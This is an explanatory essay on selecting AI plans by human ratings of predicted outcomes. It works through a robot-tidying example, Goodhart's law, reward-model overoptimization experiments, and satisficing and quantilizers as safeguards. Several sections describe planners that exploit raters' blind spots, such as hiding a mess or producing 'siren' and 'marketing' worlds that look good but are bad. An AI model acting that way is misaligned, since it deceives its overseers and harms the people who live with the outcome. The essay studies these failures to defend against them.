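# Choosing AI plans by human approval of their predicted outcomes, and why the best-rated plan can be a bad one

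## How plans are chosen by rating their predicted outcomes

Some AI systems can predict, at least roughly, what their actions will lead to. People can direct such a system by judging its predictions before it acts. The system generates several plans, each a sequence of actions it could carry out. For each plan, a *world model*, a learned model that predicts the results of given actions, produces a *forecast* of the outcome as a picture, a video or a written description. A person, the *rater*, gives each forecast a score, its *rating*, and the system carries out the plan whose forecast has the highest rating.

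Suppose someone asks a robot to tidy their bedroom. The robot comes up with several plans and generates a picture of how the room would look after each one. The owner scores the pictures from 0 to 10 before the robot moves anything.

The main advantage of a preview is that the owner can refuse a mistake before it happens. If one of the plans is to empty every drawer onto the floor, the owner sees the heap in the picture and gives it a 1 within seconds. A robot that learned only from results would have to make the heap first, which matters much more when an action can't be undone. The owner can also recognise tidiness without having to define it. This helps because the true objective is often unavailable. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) points out that it may take too long to compute or to write down in language that people can follow,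 or may be unknown.

The trouble is that the owner scores a picture and then has to live in a room.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The proposal to let a person inspect an AI's predicted outcome goes back at least to *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted a superintelligent system to act on what humankind would want if people knew more and thought faster. In case the system worked as designed and still did harm, he suggested that the programmers might "peek" at the extrapolated outcome before irrevocably starting the system. Or they might appoint a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded, who would look at the outcome and return one bit, 1 or 0.

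Yudkowsky was undecided about this. He asked whether people in the past should be able to veto the future, and imagined Americans of 1800 looking at America in 2000. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have doubted abolition itself if it led to this. A judge's horror is therefore weak evidence that an outcome is bad. But he also had a rule that one should trust nothing until one has seen it work better than oneself. He left open whether a Last Judge would be needed once the theory was finished, and expected one to be hard to set up safely.

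A Last Judge sees one outcome and can only block it, which is much weaker selection than taking the best of many. This holds only if the programmers do not keep revising and resubmitting until the judge passes an outcome. Suppose every outcome they submit is bad and the judge wrongly passes each with a probability of 5%, independently. After fifty submissions, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A later LessWrong post, *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, makes the related argument that having a judge at the end does not make it any less urgent to work out what the AI should aim at.

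Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed replacing the real human judge with a hypothetical one. *Indirect normativity* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for saying what is good by describing a process that would find it out, and Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a description precise. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarizes his construction, which starts with a mathematical model of one human brain and specifies an environment in which it spends centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. The AI's goal is whatever utility function that brain comes up with. Nobody can compute the answer directly, just as nobody can count the primes below some extremely large number, but the definition is exact, and a capable AI might estimate it. Christiano did not think this was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling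 AI, but he claimed it was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay from Christiano's blog, expresses the same idea as a function. The utility U(w) of a possible world w is how good Christiano would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection. To choose an action by U, an AI also needs a way to work out which worlds the action can be expected to lead to, and Christiano wanted to leave that question to the AI as well. So he defined a parallel function, U′(a), which is how good he would judge the action a to be after the same kind of reflection. He adds that U′ may even be easier to define than U, because possible worlds are huge and complicated, and a person might have to think for so long to evaluate one that he became someone quite different, whereas actions are "close to home".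 Approval-directed agents similarly take the action they expect their rater to rate highest on reflection.

Bostrom's own version, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), is closer to the robot. He distinguished an oracle, which only answers questions, from a genie, which carries out a command and waits for the next, and a sovereign, which acts on its own over long periods. A *genie-with-a-preview* describes what it will do before doing it, and a sovereign could have the same feature.

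*Superintelligence 15*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, gives reasons to doubt that the preview would help much. The future is large and a conversation is short, so the genie has to summarise. If its picture of human values is subtly wrong, the summary will probably leave out the detail that ruins the outcome, since the genie has no reason to think it important. A preview does help when the genie has identified a feature that might bother people but is unsure whether it would. The notes add that someone has to be there to consent, and that a system that must wait for a person at every turn may lose out to systems that do not.

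### Three errors between the rating and the true value

In the bedroom example, the robot now has four serious plans. The *true value* of a plan is how good its real outcome is by the standards of the people concerned, measured on the same scale as the rating. Here, those standards are the owner's.

Plan A tidies the room properly. The owner rates the predicted picture 7, which matches the plan's true value. Plan B pushes the mess under the bed. The picture shows a spotless floor, so the owner rates it 9, but the true value is 3. Plan C stacks everything in crates. The world model wrongly predicts that the stack will stay up, so the owner rates the picture 8, but the stack actually falls over and the true value is 1. Plan D arranges the furniture neatly in front of the fire exit. The picture shows the blocked exit, but the owner overlooks it and gives a rating of 8, while the true value is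 4.

The overrated plans go wrong at different points, and a little notation keeps the points apart. For a plan p, let x be the real outcome, x̂ the outcome that the world model predicts, and V the true value of an outcome. Let S be the score that a flawless judge would give on seeing only the picture and taking it at face value, and let R be the rating that the owner actually gives. Then

$$R - V(x) \;=\; \big[V(\hat{x}) - V(x)\big] \;+\; \big[S - V(\hat{x})\big] \;+\; \big[R - S\big].$$

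V(x̂) and S each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and the two sides are always equal. The first bracket is the *forecast error*, which arises when the predicted outcome differs from the real one. The second is the *display error*, which arises when the picture leaves things out. The third is the *judgement error*, which arises when the rater misjudges what the picture does show.

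| Plan | Rating R | Picture S | Predicted outcome V(x̂) | True value V(x) | Forecast error | Display error | Judgement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tidies properly | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: hides the mess | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| C: stacks crates | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| D: blocks the exit | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The robot carries out B, and the owner gets a room worth 3 when A would have given a room worth 7. Fixing one error is not enough to make the robot choose A. If the robot adds a view from under the bed, B's rating drops to 3, and C and D tie for first place at 8. If it also gets a better world model, D wins alone. A wins only if the owner also notices the exit. The errors don't have to disappear completely, because A wins once B's rating exceeds its true value by less than 4, C's by less than 6 and D's by less than 3.

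The line between display error and judgement error depends partly on convention. A flawless judge who knew that tidying robots sometimes use the space under the bed would not assume that a spotless floor meant a tidy room, and might score B's picture at 7. Plan B would then have a display error of 4 and a judgement error of 2. The total is still 6, but the suggested remedy changes. The original split suggests adding another camera angle, while this one perhaps also calls for a more suspicious owner.

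Errors can also be negative, and Yudkowsky's visitor from 1800 makes a large negative judgement error by voting down a better world. Christiano's idealised judge is an attempt to make the last two brackets zero by giving the judge the whole world to examine and centuries to think about it. This works by definition, but only for someone who accepts that "good" means whatever the judge would conclude after such reflection. It also adds a new error, because the AI cannot run the reflection and has to guess its result.

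In the worst case, the display and judgement errors arise because a powerful search has found a future that looks wonderful in every respect a rater would check but is terrible in others (a "siren world").

### Choosing with ratings and training on them

The owner in the example gives four ratings to make one choice, and no model is trained on them. In machine learning, developers often collect ratings for many cases and use them to train a *reward model*, which predicts how people would rate new cases. They then have a planner search for plans that the reward model scores highly, or they train the system itself until its behaviour scores highly.

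An owner who needs ten seconds per picture can rate 360 plans in an hour, whereas a reward model can score as many as the available computing power allows, including plans unlike any that a person has rated. Using a reward model also adds a fourth bracket to the decomposition above, the model's prediction minus the rating the person would have given. Mistakes also last longer. An owner who is fooled by plan B once has one badly tidied room, but if B's picture gets a 9 in the training data, the robot may learn to hide things habitually.

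A reward model can also go wrong when each rating it learned from was reasonable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimised against such a model, gives a hypothetical case in which longer answers tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long. The reward model may then learn to use length as a sign of quality, and optimising against it produces longer answers that are no better.

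### Goodhart's law

In both settings somebody picks whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure. Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They write G for the true score of a proposal, such as a strategic plan, M for its measured score, and ξ = M − G for the discrepancy. In the robot's case M is the rating, G is the true value, and ξ is the sum of the three errors.

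The *Goodhart effect* is the loss of true value that comes from selecting on an imperfect measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines it by its cause, the collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy under optimisation. The paper's basic model of selection keeps only the cases that score at least c. In the bedroom example, suppose we add two plainly bad plans to the four, emptying the drawers (rated 1, worth 1) and doing nothing (rated 2, worth 2). Across all six plans, the ratings are a passable guide, with a correlation of about 0.41 between rating and true value. Among the four plans rated 7 or more, the correlation is about −0.65. The owner's ratings screen out the bad plans but tend to rank the rest in the wrong order.

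Manheim and Garrabrant separate four ways in which this comes about.

- *Regressional*: choosing on a proxy that equals the goal plus noise also chooses for the noise. If the owner's scores wobble by a point from one picture to the next, the winner will tend to be a plan that got a lucky wobble.
- *Extremal*: selection moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A world model that has only seen stacks of two crates may be badly wrong about stacks of six.
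- *Causal*: the person using the measure intervenes, and the intervention breaks the link, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades by altering them. Acting only on the part of the room that the camera covers comes close to this.
- *Adversarial*: another agent with goals of its own exploits the measure. The stock example is the story, possibly a legend, of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the British bounty on dead ones.

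Any of the three errors can come from more than one of these mechanisms. Plan B, for instance, might win because the robot happened to find it among many harmless plans, or because a planner aiming for high ratings had learned that owners do not look under beds. The table would be the same in both cases, but the second robot will look for another blind spot once the owner starts checking under beds. Evidence about the milder mechanisms may not help much in predicting what the second robot does. The models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* were too weak to manipulate their reward model on purpose, and the paper warns that the patterns it found may not hold once models can.

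The sources disagree less about regressional Goodhart than they seem to. Manheim and Garrabrant write that it "cannot be avoided", while *Embedded Agency* (2019), which illustrates it with drafting basketball players on height alone, treats it as probably the easiest kind to beat ("just use Bayes!"). Bayesian reasoning does let the owner lower a high rating towards the average, so the finished room is less of a disappointment. But if every plan's rating is equally noisy, this adjustment doesn't change the order of the plans, and the robot carries out the same one.

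## How picking the top rating favours overrated plans

Four invented plans can't show how often the best-rated plan disappoints, or whether it helps to compare more of them. That takes a model of the errors. The simplest one lumps the forecast, display and judgement errors together into a single random amount E on top of the true value V:

$$R = V + E.$$

Suppose V and E are independent and both follow normal distributions with mean zero. Zero now means an average plan, so a rating of 2 is two points better than average on this scale and has nothing to do with the owner's 0 to 10. Write σ²_V and σ²_E for the two variances. The expected true value of a plan with rating r is

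$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid R=r] \;=\; r\,\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}.$$

For normal variables, the best guess of V given R is proportional to R, with slope Cov(V, R)/Var(R). Because E is independent of V, the covariance is σ²_V and the variance of R is the sum of the variances of V and E. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* proves this formula, and an approximate version for errors that are small and bounded instead of normal.

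If the true values and the rating errors both have variance 1, a plan's expected true value is half its rating. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54. Ratings have a standard deviation of √2, so the best of ten ratings averages 1.54 × √2, or 2.18, and the plan that earned it has an expected true value of 1.09. The expected true value of the top-rated plan rises to 1.77 with 100 plans, 2.29 with 1,000 and 2.72 with 10,000, but its average rating is twice as high in each case. An owner who lets the robot compare 10,000 plans and trusts the ratings therefore expects a room worth 5.45 and gets one worth 2.72 on average. The top-rated plan is still the best choice for an owner who has only the ratings to go by.

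*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this gap its name. In its example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and an analyst estimates each one without bias, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who takes it at face value can expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, and this pattern remained after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the paper's figures. Their remedy is the Bayesian adjustment in the formula above.

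When the errors differ in size, the adjustment can also change which plan the owner should choose. Suppose plan A has a rating of 3 with an error variance of 1, and plan B has a rating of 4 with an error variance of 3, perhaps because the world model has seen few plans like B. A's expected true value is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and B's is 4 × 1/4 = 1, so the owner should choose A. But she has to know how uncertain each rating is, which is hard to judge because a very wrong forecast looks as precise as a good one.

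### A few plans that only look good

So far more search has always helped. Now add a rare kind of plan to the mix. One plan in 10,000 produces a forecast that beats every ordinary forecast, and its true value is −10. Let m(n) be the expected true value of the best-rated of n ordinary plans, and let p = 1/10,000. If there is no rigged plan among the n, the robot carries out the best-rated ordinary one. Otherwise it carries out a rigged one. The expected true value of its choice is

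$$(1-p)^n\, m(n) \;-\; 10\,\big[1-(1-p)^n\big].$$

| Plans compared | Best rating, ordinary plans only | True value, ordinary plans only | Chance that a rigged plan is present | True value with rigged plans in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.0% | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 9.5% | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 63.2% | −5.32 |

The value of the choice peaks because each tenfold increase in the number of plans searched adds less benefit than the one before (about 0.7, then 0.5, then 0.4), while the chance of finding a rigged plan rises almost tenfold each time until it nears 1. The value is highest, at about 1.7, when the robot searches around 200 plans. Beyond roughly 2,200 plans, the robot would do better on average by picking one at random.

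The owner gets very little warning of this. If rigged plans have a rating of 10, the correlation between rating and true value across all plans falls only from 0.71 to 0.69. She also can't calculate the stopping point without knowing how common and how bad rigged plans are. One option when she doesn't know this is to use a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-rated fraction of ordinary plans.

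### The tail of the error

A very high rating can come from a very good plan or from a very large error in the rating, and rigged plans are an extreme case of the second. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose a plan's true value is between 0 and 1 and its rating is 20. The error in the rating is 19 if the true value is 1, and 20 if it is 0. For normal errors with variance 1, an error of 19 is about 300 million times as likely as an error of 20, so the rating is overwhelming evidence that the true value is 1 rather than 0. For exponential errors, whose density falls by the same factor with every unit, the ratio is 2.7, and it would also be 2.7 for a rating of 200. For power-law errors, whose density falls as x to the power −3.5, the ratio is 1.20 at a rating of 20 and 1.02 at a rating of 200. With such errors, a rating of 200 shows that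 the rating is badly wrong but is almost no evidence about the plan's true value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze how this affects selection. They keep only the top fraction α of proposals by measured score and study how the correlation between score and goal changes as α shrinks.

With normal errors and a normally distributed goal, the correlation among the top proposals goes to zero very slowly, and the expected true value keeps rising. With exponential errors and a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation reaches zero at some finite α, after which the expected true value stays constant. This is the weak form of Goodhart's law. The strong form occurs with power-law errors and the same goal, where the correlation turns negative and the expected true value rises, then drops sharply, and in the limit returns to that of a random choice.

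In the power-law case, the harm starts when the fraction kept is about as small as the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's, which is √(ρ⁻² − 1) for an overall correlation ρ between score and goal. A score with a correlation of 0.9 is therefore safe only for picking roughly the top half. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and picking the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995, which few human ratings come near.

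El-Mhamdi and Hoang also consider heavy-tailed goals, where a few proposals are enormously better than the rest. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the correlation between score and goal among the top-scoring plans approaches 1. If the error's tail is much heavier, that correlation turns negative, though perhaps only under very strict selection. In one of their examples, the harm begins only when the selection is as strict as one in four million, so a trial with a few thousand plans would not reveal it.

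All of these results assume that the error is independent of the true value. Under that assumption, if true values have an upper and lower limit, even unlimited selection leaves the owner with a plan no worse than average. Selection can do worse than that when the error depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but a heavier tail for worse plans. Selecting on the score then drives the expected true value to minus infinity.

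Picking the top rating can favour bad plans even when the rating errors are normally distributed. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) simulated selection with normal errors whose spread was largest for the worst candidates. Picking the top-scored of up to 512 candidates could give a worse result than picking at random, in one case even though the scores had a ranking accuracy of 0.83. If a good plan's error has a standard deviation of 1 and a bad plan's has a standard deviation of 2, a rating of 10 takes an error of about ten standard deviations for the good plan but only about five for the bad one. The bad plan's lower true value makes hardly any difference at a rating that high.

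### Walking into a fence

Robots and language models often learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which the system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, rather than comparing finished plans. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain why an imperfect reward, here called the *proxy*, can help at first and then do harm.

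We can describe a way of behaving by a list of numbers, one for each pair of situation and action, recording how often the system takes that action in that situation (with later steps counting for less). Each way of behaving is then a point in space. The points the system can reach form a solid with flat faces, because the system has a fixed total amount of time and must get to a situation before it can act there. The total reward is a weighted sum of the numbers, so any reward function corresponds to a direction, and points further in that direction have more reward. The proxy and the true reward are two directions with some angle between them.

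Suppose the owner of a fenced field wants a walker to go as far as possible in a direction 30 degrees north of east, but tells her to go north. The two directions are 60 degrees apart, so every 10 metres north also take her 5 metres in the direction the owner wants. Then she reaches a fence that runs 30 degrees north of west. She can still get further north by following it, so she does, but every 10 metres along the fence undo 5 metres of her progress in the owner's direction. The angle between the instruction and the owner's wish is the same as before, but the fence now limits which way she can move.

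Training that follows the steepest path works the same way. Inside the solid, following any proxy less than 90 degrees from the true reward raises the true reward. At each new face, the path turns further from the proxy's direction, so it gains less proxy reward per unit of distance. At some turn the true reward may start to fall, and the risk is greater at later turns.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy reward harder first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They used small simulated worlds: grids to cross, a grid with a cliff, random networks of states, and trees. They paired true rewards with proxies that differed from them by varying amounts, and varied how hard the system optimised. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points. In the rest, it usually kept rising.

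Their remedy is a rule for when to stop training. If the owner knows that the proxy is at most θ degrees away from the true reward, a step at an angle φ from the proxy is sure to increase the true reward as long as φ + θ is less than 90 degrees or, equivalently, cos φ is greater than sin θ. Here cos φ is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance, as a share of the most that any step could gain. Training should stop as soon as this share falls below sin θ. For the walker, θ is 60 degrees and sin θ is 0.87, but walking along the fence takes her only 0.5 metres north per metre walked, so she should stop when she reaches it.

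The rule prevented the fall in all of their experiments. It also reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the kind of world and its size, because it halts as soon as the reward would fall under any one candidate for the true reward, even if it would rise under nearly all the others. The rule also needs a trustworthy θ, because if the proxy is further off than the owner thinks, the result may be as bad as with no rule at all. She could estimate θ by rating a sample of real outcomes, but she would then have to experience those outcomes directly, which the previews were meant to spare her.

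### Measuring the fall

Measuring how true value changes under selection requires knowing the true value, and collecting enough careful human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the first systematic measurement, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model, then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the results. Finally, they optimised answers to score well on the small models and measured how the gold scores changed.

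They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest score wins, which is how the robot chooses its plan. The other way was reinforcement learning. To put a number on selection pressure they used the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand. With d for its square root, the gold scores followed these curves:

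$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gold score returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls more slowly. The three researchers settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 to test its prediction.

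The two terms match the two halves of the table. The best of n normal draws grows roughly in proportion to d, so plain noise would produce a straight line with a reduced slope and no peak. The gold score did fall, so plain noise can't fully explain the result. The paper attributes the β term mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes the answers away from the kind the reward model learned to judge.

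Larger reward models did better. In best-of-n sampling both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning α stayed about the same and only β shrank, so a bigger reward model mainly delayed the fall in gold score. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model (6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion) gained less from the optimisation because it started out better, but the gap between its reward-model score and its gold score was almost the same. Training a new reward model on fresh comparisons partway through should help too. By the paper's calculation, splitting the same distance into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score if the constants stay the same. This would not reduce the α term, so the loss from plain noise would remain.

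How the peak depends on the amount of data stayed unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design on a larger scale. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their reward models had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and they compared up to 8,192 answers per question. They varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. In their theoretical model the true values are independent normal draws, and the gain over a random answer can't exceed

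$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the true values, K is the KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. M comparisons touch at most 2M answers. About all the rest the rater has revealed nothing, so at best the system is choosing the top one of those 2M. If every answer is relevant to every question, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by less than 40%.

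The best gold score that Aouad and colleagues observed closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm explained almost as much (99.0%), and the square root fitted clearly better only for the two larger reward models. With either curve, many more ratings allow only a little more search.

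A gold model is itself a model, so its ratings can be wrong. Gui and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions whose answers can be checked. They took a public collection of answers to tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and programming, with 32 answers per question, and had 13 reward models rank them. That gave 65 pairings of task and reward model. In 59 of them, the answers in the top eighth of the ranking were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in programming. With Eurus-RM-7B, picking the higher-rated of two answers was better than picking at random, but by 32 answers the share of correct programs had fallen 5.9 percentage points from its peak. With three other reward models, picking by rating lowered the share of correct programs from the start. The largest loss among these was 17.1 points, and Nemotron-340B,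 by far the biggest of the three models, still lost 7.6.

It is somewhat reassuring that the failures were rare and predictable. Gui and colleagues used half the data to choose a limit on the number of answers and the other half to test it. In the six bad pairings, the limit recovered about 9 points of correctness. A reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the failures about as well as their special measure of the top ranks. But results from pools of 32 answers don't show what would happen in a search through 10,000. A defect confined to the top one in 10,000 answers has a 0.3% chance of turning up among 32, and Gui and colleagues prove that such a defect stays practically invisible until the number of answers is of the same order as its rarity (here, about 10,000).

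Training a model to raise a score optimises that score more strongly than choosing among 32 answers does, and drops in the gold score are easier to find in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to answer medical questions, with a rubric, or list of criteria, as the reward. On a benchmark outside its training data, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the score it was trained to raise kept climbing to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

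### When the rater is a person

None of these experiments measured the errors of a human judge. The gold models stood in for people and were right by definition, and the programming tasks came with tests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* lists as its main limitation that its set-up leaves out the further gap between the labels people give and what they really want. In the bedroom example's terms, the gold-model experiments measured only the error that a reward model adds when it imitates a rater, not the display error or the judgement error.

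The simple model's least realistic assumption about people is that the error is independent of the plan. The owner overrates plan B because it hides the mess, and she will overrate every other plan that hides it in the same way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that if a rater gives every plan two points too many, the ranking is unchanged and selection does no damage. The damage depends on how the error is related to the behaviour that selection favours. The same paper cites an experiment by Wahi (2026) in which an automatic search over prompts raised a system's score for well-aligned explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had picked up the right vocabulary, but its precision in finding defects was no better than before.

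Independent noise is also easier to fix than errors that raters share. Aouad and colleagues added randomness to their labels until about a third of the 300,000 differed from the gold model's verdict, and the peak still grew in much the same way. Suppose the robot's owner asks 100 friends to rate each picture and takes the average. If their errors are independent, the error variance drops from 1 to 0.01, and the best of 10,000 ordinary plans is worth 3.83 instead of 2.72. But all 100 friends see the same picture, so if one plan in 10,000 fools one of them, it probably fools most of them. When the rigged plans are included again, the expected value of the choice is −4.9, compared with −5.3 before she asked anybody.

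The table also keeps the share of rigged plans fixed at one in 10,000, as if the robot drew its plans at random. A planner that has learned what earns high ratings will propose rigged plans more often, even if nobody meant it to. In the extreme case it produces marketing worlds, which are futures proposed because they appeal to the rater. If the share of rigged plans rises to one in 100, searching 100 plans has an expected value of −5.7, slightly worse than searching 10,000 plans at the original share.

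A real owner also can't rate a plan above 10. Once the robot has found several plans rated 10, the ratings no longer distinguish between them, and searching further doesn't change the expected result, which is the average value of plans rated 10. That average might be high if most of these plans really tidy the room. If most only produce a picture of a tidy room, she would have done better with a shorter search that never got past 8.

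## Searching less hard

If the worst plans are concentrated at the very top of the ratings, the owner can protect herself by selecting less strictly, without first finding out what is wrong with her ratings.

### Settling for a good enough plan

The simplest way to search less hard is *satisficing*. The owner sets a minimum rating, and the robot carries out a plan that meets it. The robot can pick at random among the acceptable plans or stop at the first one it finds, which is equivalent if it generates plans in random order. Rigged plans also meet the minimum, but having the highest rating no longer gives them an advantage, so the chance of picking one is just their share of the acceptable plans.

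In the earlier example, one plan in 10,000 has a rating of 10 and a true value of −10, while ordinary ratings average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.41. An owner who accepts the first plan rated above 3 looks at about 59 plans on average. The plan she accepts is rigged 0.6% of the time, and its expected true value is about 1.7. If she waits for a rating above 6, the plan is rigged 90% of the time and its expected true value is −8.7, because rigged plans are about nine times as common as ordinary plans rated above 6. A high threshold can therefore be as dangerous as a long search, and she can't tell from the ratings when the threshold is too high.

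A person choosing among plans could also keep taking the top-rated one but compare fewer plans. This is harder when the options are whole futures for the world. A thousand random futures are very unlikely to include a deceptive one, but they probably don't include a good one either. Finding a good one might require comparing a trillion futures, and each one added raises the chance of including a deceptive one.

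One way to ease this tension is to search only futures that people could realistically choose. Suppose 25 yes-or-no decisions will strongly shape the future. They combine in 2²⁵ ways, which gives about 33 million possible futures. Because people picked the decisions for their importance, this set is more likely than a random one to include an acceptable future. None of the decisions can be to hand control to a system that itself aims for high ratings. Even with that restriction, the set will probably include deceptive futures unless they are much rarer than one in 33 million. At the rate in the bedroom example, one in 10,000, it would contain about 3,400 of them.

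Searching fewer futures lowers the risk of choosing a deceptive one, even though a random smaller set has, on average, the same share of good futures. The future with the top rating wins, so a single deceptive one beats any number of good ones. Suppose one future in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is deceptive. A search through 10¹⁰² random futures should find about a hundred acceptable ones, and its chance of including a deceptive one is 10⁻¹⁸. A search through 10¹²² futures will almost certainly include a deceptive one and choose it. Stopping at the first acceptable future is safer still, with a 10⁻²⁰ chance of choosing a deceptive one.

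The objection is stronger against the idea that a high rating is suspicious in itself. The best-rated future is probably not the truly best one, but it may still be better than a random acceptable one. If the rating errors are just random noise, it will be better on average, and searching less only loses value. The case for searching less depends on bad plans being over-represented among the highest-rated ones.

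### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned satisficing into a rule with a guarantee, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her *quantilizer* starts from a *base distribution* γ, which gives each plan a probability, for example the probability that a person would carry it out. Starting with the best-rated plan and working down, it keeps plans until their probabilities add up to a fraction q. Then it picks one of these at random, in proportion to γ. With q = 1, the robot imitates people. As q approaches 0, it picks the best-rated plan that a person might conceivably carry out.

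The guarantee takes two steps. A plan outside the top fraction has no chance of selection, and a plan inside it has its old probability divided by q. So if Q(p) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing plan p, then Q(p) ≤ γ(p)/q for every plan. Now let h(p) be the harm that p would do, which is zero or positive. Multiplying both sides by h(p) and adding up over all plans gives

$$\sum_p Q(p)\,h(p) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_p \gamma(p)\,h(p).$$

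A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the robot drew a plan straight from γ. That is at most 10 times when q = 10% and at most 100 times when q = 1%. This bound doesn't depend on what the harm is, whether the rater can see it, or how it relates to the rating.

In the bedroom example, a plan drawn at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being rigged. A quantilizer with q = 1% raises that chance to 1 in 100, and the plan it picks has an expected true value of 1.77.

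| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of a rigged plan | True value, ordinary plans only | True value with rigged plans in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1% | 1% | 1.88 | 1.77 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2.38 | 1.16 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 2.80 | −10 |

Taking the best of 100 random plans also makes any one plan at most 100 times more likely, so it has the same ceiling on harm. Its expected true value was 1.66, a little lower than the quantilizer's. This fits Taylor's result that no other rule with the same ceiling gives a higher expected rating. The quantilizer takes more work, though. To approximate it, the robot could draw 10,000 plans, have the owner rate them all and choose at random among the best 100. At ten seconds a picture, the rating would take 28 hours.

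Quantilizers can close a loophole in satisficing. The satisficing rule allows a plan that builds a second machine to push the rating as high as possible, which is a very effective way to clear the bar. People tidying bedrooms almost never build such a machine, so γ gives that plan a tiny probability, and the quantilizer can multiply that probability by at most 1/q.

Searching less hard only helps if the base distribution is safe. *Embedded Agency* compares the distribution to a heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who picks at random will very likely get a good one, without having to trust any particular apple. But if one person in 100 tidies by pushing everything under the bed, and the pictures of those rooms get the highest ratings, then the top 1% consists entirely of such plans and the robot hides the mess every time. The bound still holds, because hiding the mess is exactly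 100 times as common as in the base distribution.

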